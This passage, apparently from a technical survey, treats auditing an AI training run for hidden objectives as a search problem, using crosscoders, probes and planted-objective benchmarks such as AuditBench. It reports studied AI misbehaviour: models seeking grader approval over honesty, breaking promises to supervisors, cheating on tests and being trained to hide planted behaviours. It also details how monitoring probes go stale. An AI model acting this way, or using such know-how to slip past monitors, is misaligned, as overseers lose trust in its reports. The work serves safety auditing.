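Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied fewer checkpoints but also estimated how much each feature mattered to the model's grammar. They used three models with about a billion parameters each and chose checkpoints where grammar scores or activations changed noticeably, measuring training by the number of *tokens*, or pieces of text, that the model had processed:

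| Model | Checkpoints, in tokens of training |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

Pythia's accuracy at making verbs agree with their subjects rose from about 50 percent to over 90 percent between the first and third checkpoints. Features that detected particular word fragments faded, while features for broader grammatical classes appeared and grew stronger, some of them after accuracy had levelled off.

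One Pythia feature, which detects "man", had 52 percent of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 1 percent at 4 billion and 46 percent at 286 billion. An auditor who looked only at the middle checkpoint would have dismissed it. In BLOOM, features for single languages gave way to features shared by several. A motion law can represent such a merger by sending two cells' probability into one, but a split is harder to represent because one target would then occupy two cells.

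He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, applied the idea to weights instead of activations. They followed the *unembedding matrix*, which turns a model's last internal state into a score for every possible next token. For each of three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B, they fitted one dictionary across 32 checkpoints. In the Pythia models, the matrix reorganised between about 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through training, and 20 of 21 fitted dictionaries showed the same window. The biggest changes in OLMo came at 1 to 3 percent, but this timing could be due to chance.

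The choice of checkpoints strongly affected how features seemed to develop. In Pythia-1B, 24 percent of features appeared early and then decayed. When He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02 percent showed this pattern. An auditor's estimate of a motion law from either set would therefore depend on when the model was saved.

He and colleagues also show that a feature can be readable from a model's activations before it appears in the model's behaviour. By step 512, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's last internal state could identify almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was still no better than chance. A search for a feature might therefore succeed at a checkpoint where the measured tendency is absent. The gap closed later in training, and the experiment concerned grammar, so it's unclear how often the same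 gap occurs with objectives.

### What a crosscoder can get wrong

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) treats crosscoder features as approximations rather than ground truth, because a different fit may divide up the same activations differently. In its study of a small image classifier that learned five tasks in turn, the features mostly faded as training moved on to new tasks, but the study did not test whether another crosscoder would give the same result.

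Ordinary crosscoders also tend to make checkpoints look more alike than they are. Only a limited number of features can be active at once, and according to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which compares models before and after narrow fine-tuning, shared features crowd out new ones. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) finds that crosscoders overestimate what two models share when their activations differ a lot, so widely separated checkpoints may be especially risky to compare this way.

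One remedy is to reserve some features for one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this by fixing the other model's decoder norm at exactly zero, a value that ordinary crosscoders practically never reach. A reserved feature counts as new by design, so the auditor still has to check that it reflects a real difference.

New features are often hard to interpret. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model it came from, they found four to five thousand features specific to each model, out of a million. Most had no obvious meaning. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such features tend to be active often and to mix several meanings.

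A crosscoder also treats a feature as the same if it responds to the same text, even if the model now uses it differently. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared features whose directions in the two models were almost unrelated or even opposed, and suspected that the fine-tuned model was using old concepts in new ways. For example, a feature that responds to signs of a human grader could exist long before the model starts optimising for the grader's approval, and its decoder norm might not change when that happens.

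### Subtracting one checkpoint from another

An auditor can also compare two checkpoints without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of unrelated text through models before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted one set of middle-layer activations from the other at the first five tokens and averaged the differences. They then translated the average into words, and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text.

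The difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". Minder and colleagues gave such results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent identified the broad objective 91 percent of the time with five questions to the models. A similar agent without the activation differences identified it 39 percent of the time, even with 50 questions.

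These differences show what changed between two checkpoints, so subtraction would mostly cancel out an objective that was already present at the first and stayed the same. The method also gives the auditor a subject to investigate rather than a cell, so it may be most useful for adding to a list of candidate objectives.

The traces are probably so clear because every example in the fine-tuning data had the same theme. The model could do better on that data by representing the theme all the time, even on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the activations along the difference with the original model's values. The models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

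Ordinary training mixes many subjects, so it is less likely to make a model do this. When Minder and colleagues added one unrelated example for every ten fine-tuning examples, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the core topic. Broad training for chat left little or no trace.

Using the 91 percent success rate as the detection probability for an ordinary training run would therefore be dangerous, because an audit that found nothing would seem more reassuring than it should.

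## What is known about how objectives change during training

After choosing the cells, an auditor also needs the probability that an objective moves from one cell to another between checkpoints to run the search. Researchers have mostly modelled how other things change, such as the weights or summary statistics of the training run. The closest they have come to tracking an objective is measuring how strongly a model shows one tendency at several checkpoints.

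### Hidden states of a training run

*Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the most literal motion law for training. The researchers trained small networks 40 times on the same task, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They fitted a *hidden Markov model* to the runs. In this model, a run is always in one of a few states and moves between them as a Markov chain. The states can't be observed directly, but each produces measurements scattered around its own average.

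1. At each checkpoint, compute 14 summary numbers from the weights, such as their mean, their variance and their *L2 norm*, a measure of their overall size.
2. Rescale each number so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the run.
3. Fit the model to 80 percent of the runs with the Baum–Welch algorithm. This alternates between estimating which state each checkpoint was in and re-estimating the transition probabilities and the averages.
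4. Try different numbers of states, and choose among them using the other 20 percent of the runs, with a penalty for extra states.

The third step uses a forward and a backward sweep much like those in Brown's search algorithm, except that Baum–Welch multiplies by the chance of the measurements at each checkpoint rather than the chance that a search misses the target.

In one task, the network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Networks trained on this task first memorise the examples and only later learn the general rule, a delay known as *grokking*. Some runs went straight from the starting state to the state where they had learned the rule, while others went through one or two extra states and took thousands more passes through the data. The fast runs began with a drop in the L2 norm of about 1.7 standard deviations, and the slow ones with a drop of either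 0.6 or 2.1.

Hu and colleagues call a state a *detour* if some runs skip it and runs that spend more time in it tend to learn more slowly. They tested how well the share of time a run spent in each state accounted for how long the run took to learn. In the table, 1 means the states account for all the variation in learning time between runs, and 0 means they account for none of it.

| Task and set-up | Do runs take different paths? | Variation in learning time accounted for |
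|---|---|---|
| Remainder task | Yes | 0.977 |
| Remainder task, stabilised | No | 0.514 |
| Recognising photographs | No | 0.094 |
| Recognising photographs, destabilised | Yes | 0.905 |

Hu and colleagues destabilised the photograph task by removing two standard design features that keep training smooth. Twelve of the 40 runs then entered a slow state and took 7,260 steps to learn on average, while the 29 runs that moved directly from the starting state to the fast one took 3,530. One run is counted in both groups. Adding a similar stabilising feature to the remainder task and using smaller batches of examples removed the forks and made learning about 30 times faster.

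This is a real motion law, with transition probabilities estimated from repeated runs, but it describes only one training recipe. An auditor can't apply probabilities from one laboratory's runs to another's if the two laboratories train differently.

The states also describe the training run without identifying the model's objective. The 14 numbers mostly measure the size and spread of the weights. If one model aimed for accuracy and another for the grader's approval, but their weights had similar norms and variances, the method would put both in the same state.

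Hu and colleagues suggest giving the states more meaning by using the time a run spent in each state to predict some other property of the model, such as gender bias. An auditor could do this with a tendency to mislead graders, but would first have to measure that tendency in many runs. It would then be simpler to make the tendency the hidden state and treat the test scores as noisy measurements of it. Both approaches require many runs, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge may be infeasible for very large models.

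### Weights that move in a straight line

An auditor might need fewer runs if the weights moved predictably. *Reinforcement learning*, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, seems to change weights in an unusually simple way. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) takes the difference between the weights before and after this training and keeps only its largest *rank-one* part, the part formed by multiplying a single column of numbers by a single row. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that part needs about 8,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for the full difference.

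The rank-one part alone recovers over 99 percent of the improvement in reasoning. It also changes almost linearly during training, so its final value can be predicted from early checkpoints. The finding held across eight language models and seven reinforcement-learning algorithms. A method called AlphaRL uses it to extrapolate the final weights from a short early stretch of training, which makes training up to 2.5 times faster and keeps more than 96 percent of the reasoning performance.

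The weights behave a little like the submarine in search theory that picks a course at random and holds it. A searcher who has watched the first part of the path can predict most of the rest.

Those percentages measure only reasoning performance. If behaviour aimed at accuracy earns the same score on the reasoning tests as behaviour aimed at the grader's approval, recovering 99 percent of the gain doesn't show which one the model learned. The discarded part of the update adds little to the score, but it might still affect what the model does when the grader is wrong.

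A steady change in weights can also produce an uneven change in behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dishonest answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−s)), where s depends on the weights and rises steadily from −10 to 10 over the run. The model is dishonest less than 1 percent of the time in the first quarter of the run and more than 99 percent in the last quarter. The rise from 12 to 88 percent takes only a fifth of the run. An auditor who drew a straight line through the early dishonesty rates would predict almost no change for the rest of the run.

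More promisingly, the auditor could use the linearity to extrapolate the weights, load them into a model and test how that model behaves before the developer has done the training. This would forecast behaviour without a separate motion law for it. Someone would first have to check that predicted and real models show the tendency equally often, since they could match closely on reasoning and still differ in how they treat a grader.

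### Which traits training favours

Another approach is to work out which behaviours the training rewards, and how fast rewarded behaviours should spread. The simplest case has only two strategies. A model uses strategy A with probability p and strategy B the rest of the time, and A earns more reward on average by an amount Δ. Under the most basic reinforcement-learning rule, the *log-odds* of A, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), rises at a rate proportional to

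Δ · p · (1 − p).

The factor p appears because training can reinforce A only when the model tries it. At p = 0.001, the log-odds rises 250 times more slowly than at p = 0.5. If Δ stays constant while A rises from 0.1 to 90 percent of attempts, the time divides up as follows.

| Use of strategy A | Share of the total time |
|---|---|
| From 0.1 to 1 percent | 88% |
| From 1 to 10 percent | 9% |
| From 10 to 90 percent | 3% |

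Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a small model to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a strategy that is already common grows quickly and a rare one hardly grows, even if the rare one is better. Geodesic is a research group that focuses on the traits a model already has when heavy reinforcement learning begins.

Chance also matters most while strategy A is rare. If each training step uses 64 attempts and the model uses A with probability 0.001 on each attempt, about 94 percent of steps contain no use of A. A's probability could therefore start rising quickly at quite different times in two runs with the same starting model and rewards.

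The variety of training tasks probably also matters. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts during training, 100 at each of 100 kinds of task. A shortcut that works on only one kind has 100 chances to earn reward, while a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards has 10,000. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a mathematical toy model, proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out much rarer and still dominate by the end if training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor.

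Toy models can't show how fast a particular trait will spread in a real training run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to address this with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to replace qualitative arguments about why a trait becomes more common with measurements of the training pressures behind the change. The paper tests it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines.

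Of these approaches, this one could lead most directly to a motion law for the strength of a tendency. If an auditor can measure how common a trait is now and how strongly training pushes on it, they should be able to predict roughly how common it will be at the next checkpoint. The law would still cover only the traits the auditor thought to measure.

### One tendency measured through one run

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides direct evidence of drift in reward-seeking, based on saved checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained for capabilities and left out safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently.

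A model that serves its grader behaves the same as one that serves its developers whenever the grader and developers agree. To distinguish these cases, Højmark and colleagues change what the model treats as true about the grader and check whether its behaviour changes to match. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt works badly because a capable model may treat the statement as false or detect that it is being tested. Instead, they fine-tune the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that all take the preference for granted.

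The first version of the experiment gave the model only one party's preference, and it failed. One test model had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned on documents saying that EU law required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it adopted the style. Similarly, a shift towards what the grader wants could mean only that the model expects users to want the same thing.

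The working version puts two parties in conflict and uses a pair of fine-tuned copies.

1. Choose a feature f with a clear opposite. One example is building a list in Python with a one-line "comprehension" instead of a loop.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the checkpoint on documents in which the grader prefers f and a rival authority, such as users or the company's leadership, prefers the opposite.
3. Fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
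4. Give both copies the same tasks and record how often each one shows the feature.

The *grader gap* is the difference between the two rates:

gap = R(grader wants f, rival wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, rival wants f).

A positive gap means behaviour follows the grader more than the rival. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert both rates to log-odds before subtracting, because a rate already near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move.

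The experiment used three coding habits that have no right answer, with results averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap between the grader and each rival authority trended upward from the early checkpoints to the late ones, more strongly on some tasks than others. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. The training therefore seems to have increased sensitivity to the grader in particular, rather than to any authority the documents mentioned.

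Coding style is harmless, so they also tested honesty, using a task in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task and the leaders want honesty, while in the other's, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task completed. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

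| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, which gives the early gap a standard error of about 4 points and the late one about 3. Sampling error can't explain a rise of 62 points. The attempts don't measure how much the result would vary if the team repeated the fine-tuning or OpenAI repeated the whole training run.

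The fine-tuning itself also changes the model. At the early checkpoint, fine-tuning on either set of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because both sets discussed honesty so much. At the late checkpoint, the rate stayed near the original when the grader rewarded completion. The gap between the rates is therefore better evidence than either rate alone. The auditor can alter copies of the model without changing the saved checkpoint.

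To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the gaps for every version favoured the authority it had learned to please. They also tried the method on a version of the same model that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, adds a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5. That model's gap rose much less, which matched its makers' view that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

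These checks make it likely that the gap measures what it should, at least on coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, so a model might have a large gap in coding and a small one in ordinary conversation. An auditor would need separate cells for coding and conversation.

Whether a model's objective appears to have changed can depend on how it is measured. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the o3 run looked nearly the same. They reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. A motion law estimated from models' written reasoning could miss a change that shows up in the grader gap.

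Højmark and colleagues recount a related drift that Anthropic reported in its model Claude Fable 5. Probes on the model distinguish environments that are easy to exploit for reward from harder ones. This distinction grows during training, as does reasoning about graders that never appears in the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

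*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The upward trend did not replicate. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different to produce reward-seeking, or the invented documents may have influenced that model less. Two training runs aren't enough to separate these explanations. For now, an auditor should give real weight to the possibility that reward-seeking doesn't grow.

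The o3 study supplies several data points for a motion law, all from a single training run. It gives good reason to put more probability on higher levels of reward-seeking later in a similar run, but it can't show how often such runs would have turned out differently.

### Does the change come suddenly?

The timing of a change matters to a searcher almost as much as its direction. If an objective can appear at any stage of training, the transition probabilities should be spread over the whole run, but if it appears in a burst, they should be close to zero in most intervals and large in one or two.

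*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) suggests that misalignment appears late in training. Its runs lasted 40 steps, with a checkpoint every five, and on average 93 percent of task learning came before misalignment. A developer who stopped at that point could have kept most of the benefit. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) looked for a matching change inside the models but found none that it could reproduce.

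The two findings are compatible. In the example with two strategies, strategy A follows a smooth rule with no threshold, yet it stays below 1 percent for 88 percent of the time and then rises from 10 to 90 percent in the last 3 percent of the time. A behavioural test would show a late and sudden onset, even though the rule had not changed. A searcher who waited for the behaviour would miss a long period in which the strategy was present but rare.

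Checkpoint spacing also limits what can be learned about the timing of changes. With eight intervals of five steps, a tendency that is absent at step 30 and common at step 35 could have jumped at step 32 or grown steadily from step 30 to 35. Both would produce the same entry in a table of transitions between saved checkpoints. The table is detailed enough for choosing which saved checkpoint to search, but not for finding the training examples that caused the change.

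### Estimating a motion law from repeated runs

With enough runs, the estimate itself is simple. Of all the runs that were in cell i at one checkpoint, the auditor counts the share that were in cell j at the next. If n runs started in cell i and the true probability is p, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a true probability of 0.2, the number of runs makes a large difference.

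| Comparable runs | Standard error | Chance that no run makes the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 33% |
| 20 | 0.09 | 1% |
| 45 | 0.06 | 0.004% |

With five runs, the error is nearly as large as the probability. The auditor also has a one-in-three chance of never seeing the move and entering a zero in the table, which would make the search plan treat the move as impossible. One remedy is to add one imaginary run that made the move and one that didn't, which turns 0 out of 5 into 1 out of 7, or 0.14. Højmark and colleagues do the same with their behaviour rates. But with so few real runs, the imaginary ones account for much of the estimate.

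Runs are comparable only if they use the same recipe and are in the same cell at the first checkpoint. If one run in nine is in that cell, 45 runs give only five usable observations. A table for four cells has 12 probabilities to estimate, and ten checkpoints need nine such tables, or 108 probabilities. In the fork that Hu and colleagues found in their destabilised networks, 12 of 40 runs entered the slow state. It took those 40 complete training runs to estimate one probability, 0.30, with a standard error of 0.07.

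An auditor could get more data from each run by assuming that the same table applies throughout training, so that ten checkpoints supply nine moves instead of one. This is risky if the developer changes the tasks or the grader partway through. The two-strategy example raises another problem. Suppose one cell covers rates from 0.1 to 1 percent. A Markov chain gives every run in this cell the same chance of leaving, but a run that entered long ago is close to leaving, while one that has just entered still has most of the slow climb ahead. Narrower cells would help but would leave fewer observations in each.

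Measurement errors also create false motion. Suppose an objective never moves, but a test puts it in the wrong one of two cells 10 percent of the time, independently at each checkpoint. Consecutive checkpoints will then give different results 18 percent of the time, so simply counting changes would put the transition probability at about 0.18 instead of zero. A hidden Markov model can separate errors from real motion because it estimates both. Testing the same checkpoint several times would make them much easier to separate.

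Small models make repeated training runs affordable. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.5-2B 60 times from the same starting point, with the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model rated itself from 0 to 9, and that number became its reward. Half the runs used one wording for the rating question and half used another. Every run ended differently. Some models claimed human-like feelings, one type became a "Party loyalist", and another learned to declare that its own answers deserved full marks.

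Each run lasted 600 steps, and Zhong tested the model on 62 held-out prompts every 50 steps. The runs produced 720 trained checkpoints, and the transcripts are public. An auditor could sort the checkpoints into a few personas and count the transitions between them. With 30 runs for each wording, a transition probability of 0.2 out of the common starting state would have a standard error of about 0.07.

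A persona is not an internal objective, and letting a model choose its own reward probably makes the runs diverge more than an outside grader would. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project. It also contains a good example of false motion. Many of the trained models answered "yes" to almost any question, so a model that starts to claim consciousness may only have started to agree with everything. Still, the experiment suggests that the starting model and the data do not fully determine the path a training run takes. If the same is true of larger models, auditors can't reliably use one run to predict how others will develop.

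A frontier training run supplies only one path, and no developer is likely to repeat it 45 times. A developer could instead reload a late checkpoint and repeat the last tenth of training ten times with different random seeds, which would take about as much compute as one extra run. These branches would share all earlier training, so they would show the moves available to this particular model, which is what its auditor needs. But they would show only moves from the cell the model was in at the checkpoint, and someone would have to know which cell that was. This could be known for models with planted objectives.

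Until such data exist, the auditor can treat the motion law as uncertain, as a Coast Guard planner does with competing scenarios, because planning ahead with the wrong law can work out worse than not planning ahead at all. Suppose the auditor gives equal weight to two scenarios, in which the objective moves with probability 0.05 or 0.35 per interval. The weight on the faster scenario rises to only 61 percent if the objective moves in one of five comparable runs, but to 98 percent if it moves in nine of 45.

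## Whether a detector built on one checkpoint works on the next

A search plan needs detection rates as well as a motion law, and in an audit these rates can change from one checkpoint to the next. Training alters the activations a probe uses, so a probe built on one checkpoint may later miss an objective it would once have caught. The detection rate for cell j therefore needs a separate value, w(j, t), for each checkpoint t. The forward–backward algorithm handles this easily, because it only has to use each checkpoint's own rate when computing the chance of a miss.

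An auditor who uses the wrong detection rate will misjudge how much a failed search shows. In the earlier example, an audit that would catch a real objective 80 percent of the time found nothing, which raised the probability that there was no such objective from 50 to 83 percent. If training has made the probe stale, so that it now catches only 30 percent, the probability rises to just 59 percent. An auditor who thinks the probe is equally likely to be fresh or stale should put the probability at 69 percent, and should also raise the probability that the probe is stale from 50 to 59 percent.

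### How training makes a probe stale

A linear probe measures how far the activations extend along one fixed direction. Suppose honest and deceptive answers differ by two standard deviations along that direction, with the same scatter in every direction. The probe's *AUROC*, the probability that it scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, is then 0.92, while guessing would give 0.5. If further training rotates the difference by 60 degrees, only half of it lies along the probe's direction, and the AUROC falls to 0.76. Refitting the probe to the new activations would restore it to 0.92. If training instead halved the difference without rotating it, the old probe's AUROC would also fall to 0.76, but refitting wouldn't help.

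*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often probes fail after routine updates. Duan trained linear probes at six depths in two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then froze the probes and tested them on updated versions of the models, making 2,520 comparisons. Storing the weights at lower precision cut the AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9 percent of cases. Fine-tuning with small added weight matrices caused a drop that large in 43 percent of cases, or 54 percent when the underlying model was also stored at low precision.

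The damage depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. These medians cover all the updates:

| What the probe detects | AUROC before | Change in AUROC | Change in share caught, at 1% false alarms | Cases losing 0.05 AUROC or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21% |
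| Requests the model should refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | 8% |

AUROC can understate how much a probe has degraded. For high-stakes situations, AUROC fell by only 0.014, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent the probe caught about 12 percentage points fewer of the real cases. An auditor who can follow up only a few alarms should base the detection rate on the share of real cases caught at the threshold in use.

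### What refitting repairs and what remains

An auditor might most expect a model's objective to change during reinforcement learning. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested probes on Olmo 3 7B as it went through reinforcement learning on code. Each prompt pairs several names with one-word tasks, adds distracting text, and then asks for one name's task. The probe has to identify that task from the model's activations.

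The accuracy of a probe frozen on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint limited the fall to 0.792, recovering just over half of the lost accuracy.

Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against concluding from this comparison that half the loss came from a rotation of the activations and half from lost information. Refitting also corrects for stretching, shifting and mixing of the activations, so the recovered part needn't be a rotation. The remaining loss could mean that the information is still present in a form a linear probe can't use, or that the probe had too few training examples. The model may also have become worse at keeping track of the pairs, since its own accuracy on a ten-pair version fell from 59 to 51 percent over 2,400 steps. The size of the remaining loss is uncertain too, because another measurement on this training run showed no clear trend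 in the refitted probe.

The result also comes from one run and concerns a fact stated in the prompt, which may be much easier to detect than an objective. In Duan's fine-tuning experiments, retrained probes recovered far more of the loss, with a median of 98 percent across 42 cases. An auditor can't assume that either figure will hold for a new training run.

Detection can also get easier as training continues. On the same kind of task, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that probe accuracy in OLMo-2-7B rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after the first stage of training on worked examples. The old checkpoint on which an auditor built a probe therefore isn't necessarily the best one to search.

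### A probe that kept working

Some probes hold up much better. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, built one to predict whether a model in training would answer a question correctly, without having the model write an answer. A probe trained on OLMo 3 7B at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.764 at that step and 0.751 on the last checkpoint, over a million steps later. A similar probe for Apertus-8B went from 0.781 at step 400,000 to 0.743 at step 2,627,000.

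Those checkpoints come from pretraining, well after the first few thousand steps, by which point features may already have settled. The probe is also a small transformer network that takes in activations from every layer, whereas Ravulapalli and Chadha used simple linear probes. The design clearly mattered, since a probe that works by adjusting the model's own weights fell from 0.674 to 0.568 over the same stretch of training. Linear probes scored only about 0.58 even on the checkpoint where Liu and colleagues trained them.

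The biggest difference may be what the probe predicts. Hard questions tend to stay hard, so a probe can rank them fairly well even if it detects little of how the model has changed. Liu and colleagues added random noise to a checkpoint's weights, which cut its average success from 50 to 29 percent. The probe predicted a fall from 52 to only 46 percent, but it still ranked the questions with an AUROC of 0.76. A hidden objective is a property of the model, so this stable ranking is weak evidence that a probe for a hidden objective would last as long.

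### Translating new activations for an old probe

Refitting needs labelled examples at every checkpoint. *Realignment* avoids this by mapping the new model's activations, a_new, onto the old model's, a_old. The auditor runs the same text through both checkpoints and fits an affine map, which is a matrix M followed by a constant shift c, so that M·a_new + c is as close as possible to a_old. The old probe then scores the mapped activations.

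*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this on small models whose probes had fallen almost to chance, some within 1,500 further training steps. A map fitted to about 7,000 pairs of activations restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the lost performance, and nearly full recovery also required stretching or mixing them along 16 to 64 dimensions. These last two results come from three pairs of models, only one of which compares an earlier and a later checkpoint from the same run.

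In a separate test, Duan found that realignment repaired all 111 stale probes. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. Many did much better, such as the probes for personal information, which returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally.

Realignment can't restore information that is no longer linearly encoded in the model's activations. An old linear probe combined with an affine map is another linear probe, so it can't outperform the best one fitted directly to the new activations. Dingeto shows that extra training made certain words easy to detect in the activations of Pythia-160M, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. When ordinary training continued without this extra training, the AUROC of newly fitted probes fell to 0.83–0.85 within 250 steps and 0.79–0.81 after 2,000, close to the level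 of a model that never had the extra training.

A new objective may also have no counterpart in the old activations. Because the map is fitted to reproduce the old model, it may remove what the auditor is looking for. It would be safer to fit the map on neutral text and then check it on models known to have acquired an objective after the earlier checkpoint.

### A stale probe or a changed model

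A probe's score can also fall because the model has changed in the way the probe is meant to detect. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fitted truth probes to simple true and false statements, such as translations and facts about cities. They then trained the models on invented documents describing an AI system with an unusual behaviour, and applied the frozen probes to statements about whether people, companies and places exist.

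They added the documents either by training the finished model on them directly or by *grafting*, which means training the earlier base model on them and adding the resulting weight change to the finished model. In both cases, they then trained the model to hide the behaviour, either by having it imitate good answers or by having it learn from both good and bad ones. The table gives the frozen probes' AUROC for separating real things from fictional or made-up ones.

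| Model | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Trained directly on the documents | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Grafted | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Trained directly, then on good and bad answers | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Grafted, then on good and bad answers | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Trained directly, then on good answers | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Grafted, then on good answers | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Changed beliefs, rather than a probe that no longer works, probably explain much of the drop to 0.65 in Qwen. The same frozen probes still scored at least 0.968 on every directly trained Qwen model when tested on simple factual statements in the format used to train the probes. The models' answers had also changed. After direct training, Qwen gave Harry Potter a 55 percent chance of being real, up from 1 percent.

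Staleness may still explain part of it. When the factual statements were in the format used to serve the model, with no system prompt, the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.899, and to 0.835 for one planted behaviour. An auditor should therefore also test the probe on unrelated statements with known answers, in the same format as the audit. If the scores fall only on the audit material, the model is more likely to have changed.

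### Measuring the rate with planted objectives

Measuring the detection rate requires models whose objective is already known. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench* (2026). Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit it.

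An AI agent then audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best additional tool, which used another model to help generate varied text for the target to continue, raised this to 58 percent.

How the researchers had trained the models mattered just as much. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents and then been trained to imitate answers that didn't admit to it. It succeeded only 22.2 percent of the time on the hardest type, which had learned its behaviour from conversations and then been trained on both good and bad answers. Tools that examine a model's internals raised success on the easiest type from 40.2 to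 46.9 percent, but on average they slightly worsened the agent's results on models trained with both good and bad answers.

Assuming that runs are independent and all behaviours are equally hard to find, these averages imply detection rates of 0.72 and 0.25 per run, and the auditor would need about 4 and 12 runs respectively for a 95 percent chance of success. But some behaviours are harder to find than others. With chat alone, the agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and deference to users in only 17 of 64. Applying the average of these two success rates to both behaviours predicts an 84 percent chance of success after two runs, while calculating the chance separately for each behaviour gives an average of 73 percent. The detection rate therefore needs to vary by behaviour as well as by checkpoint.

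AuditBench tests one finished version of each model, and all 56 models have something to find, so its success rates don't measure false alarms. To get detection rates for a training run, an auditor could extend the approach as follows:

1. Copy an early checkpoint several times. Plant a known objective in some of the copies, using more than one method, and give the others a similar amount of neutral training.
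2. Continue the developer's usual training on every copy, saving checkpoints at the same points as in the real run.
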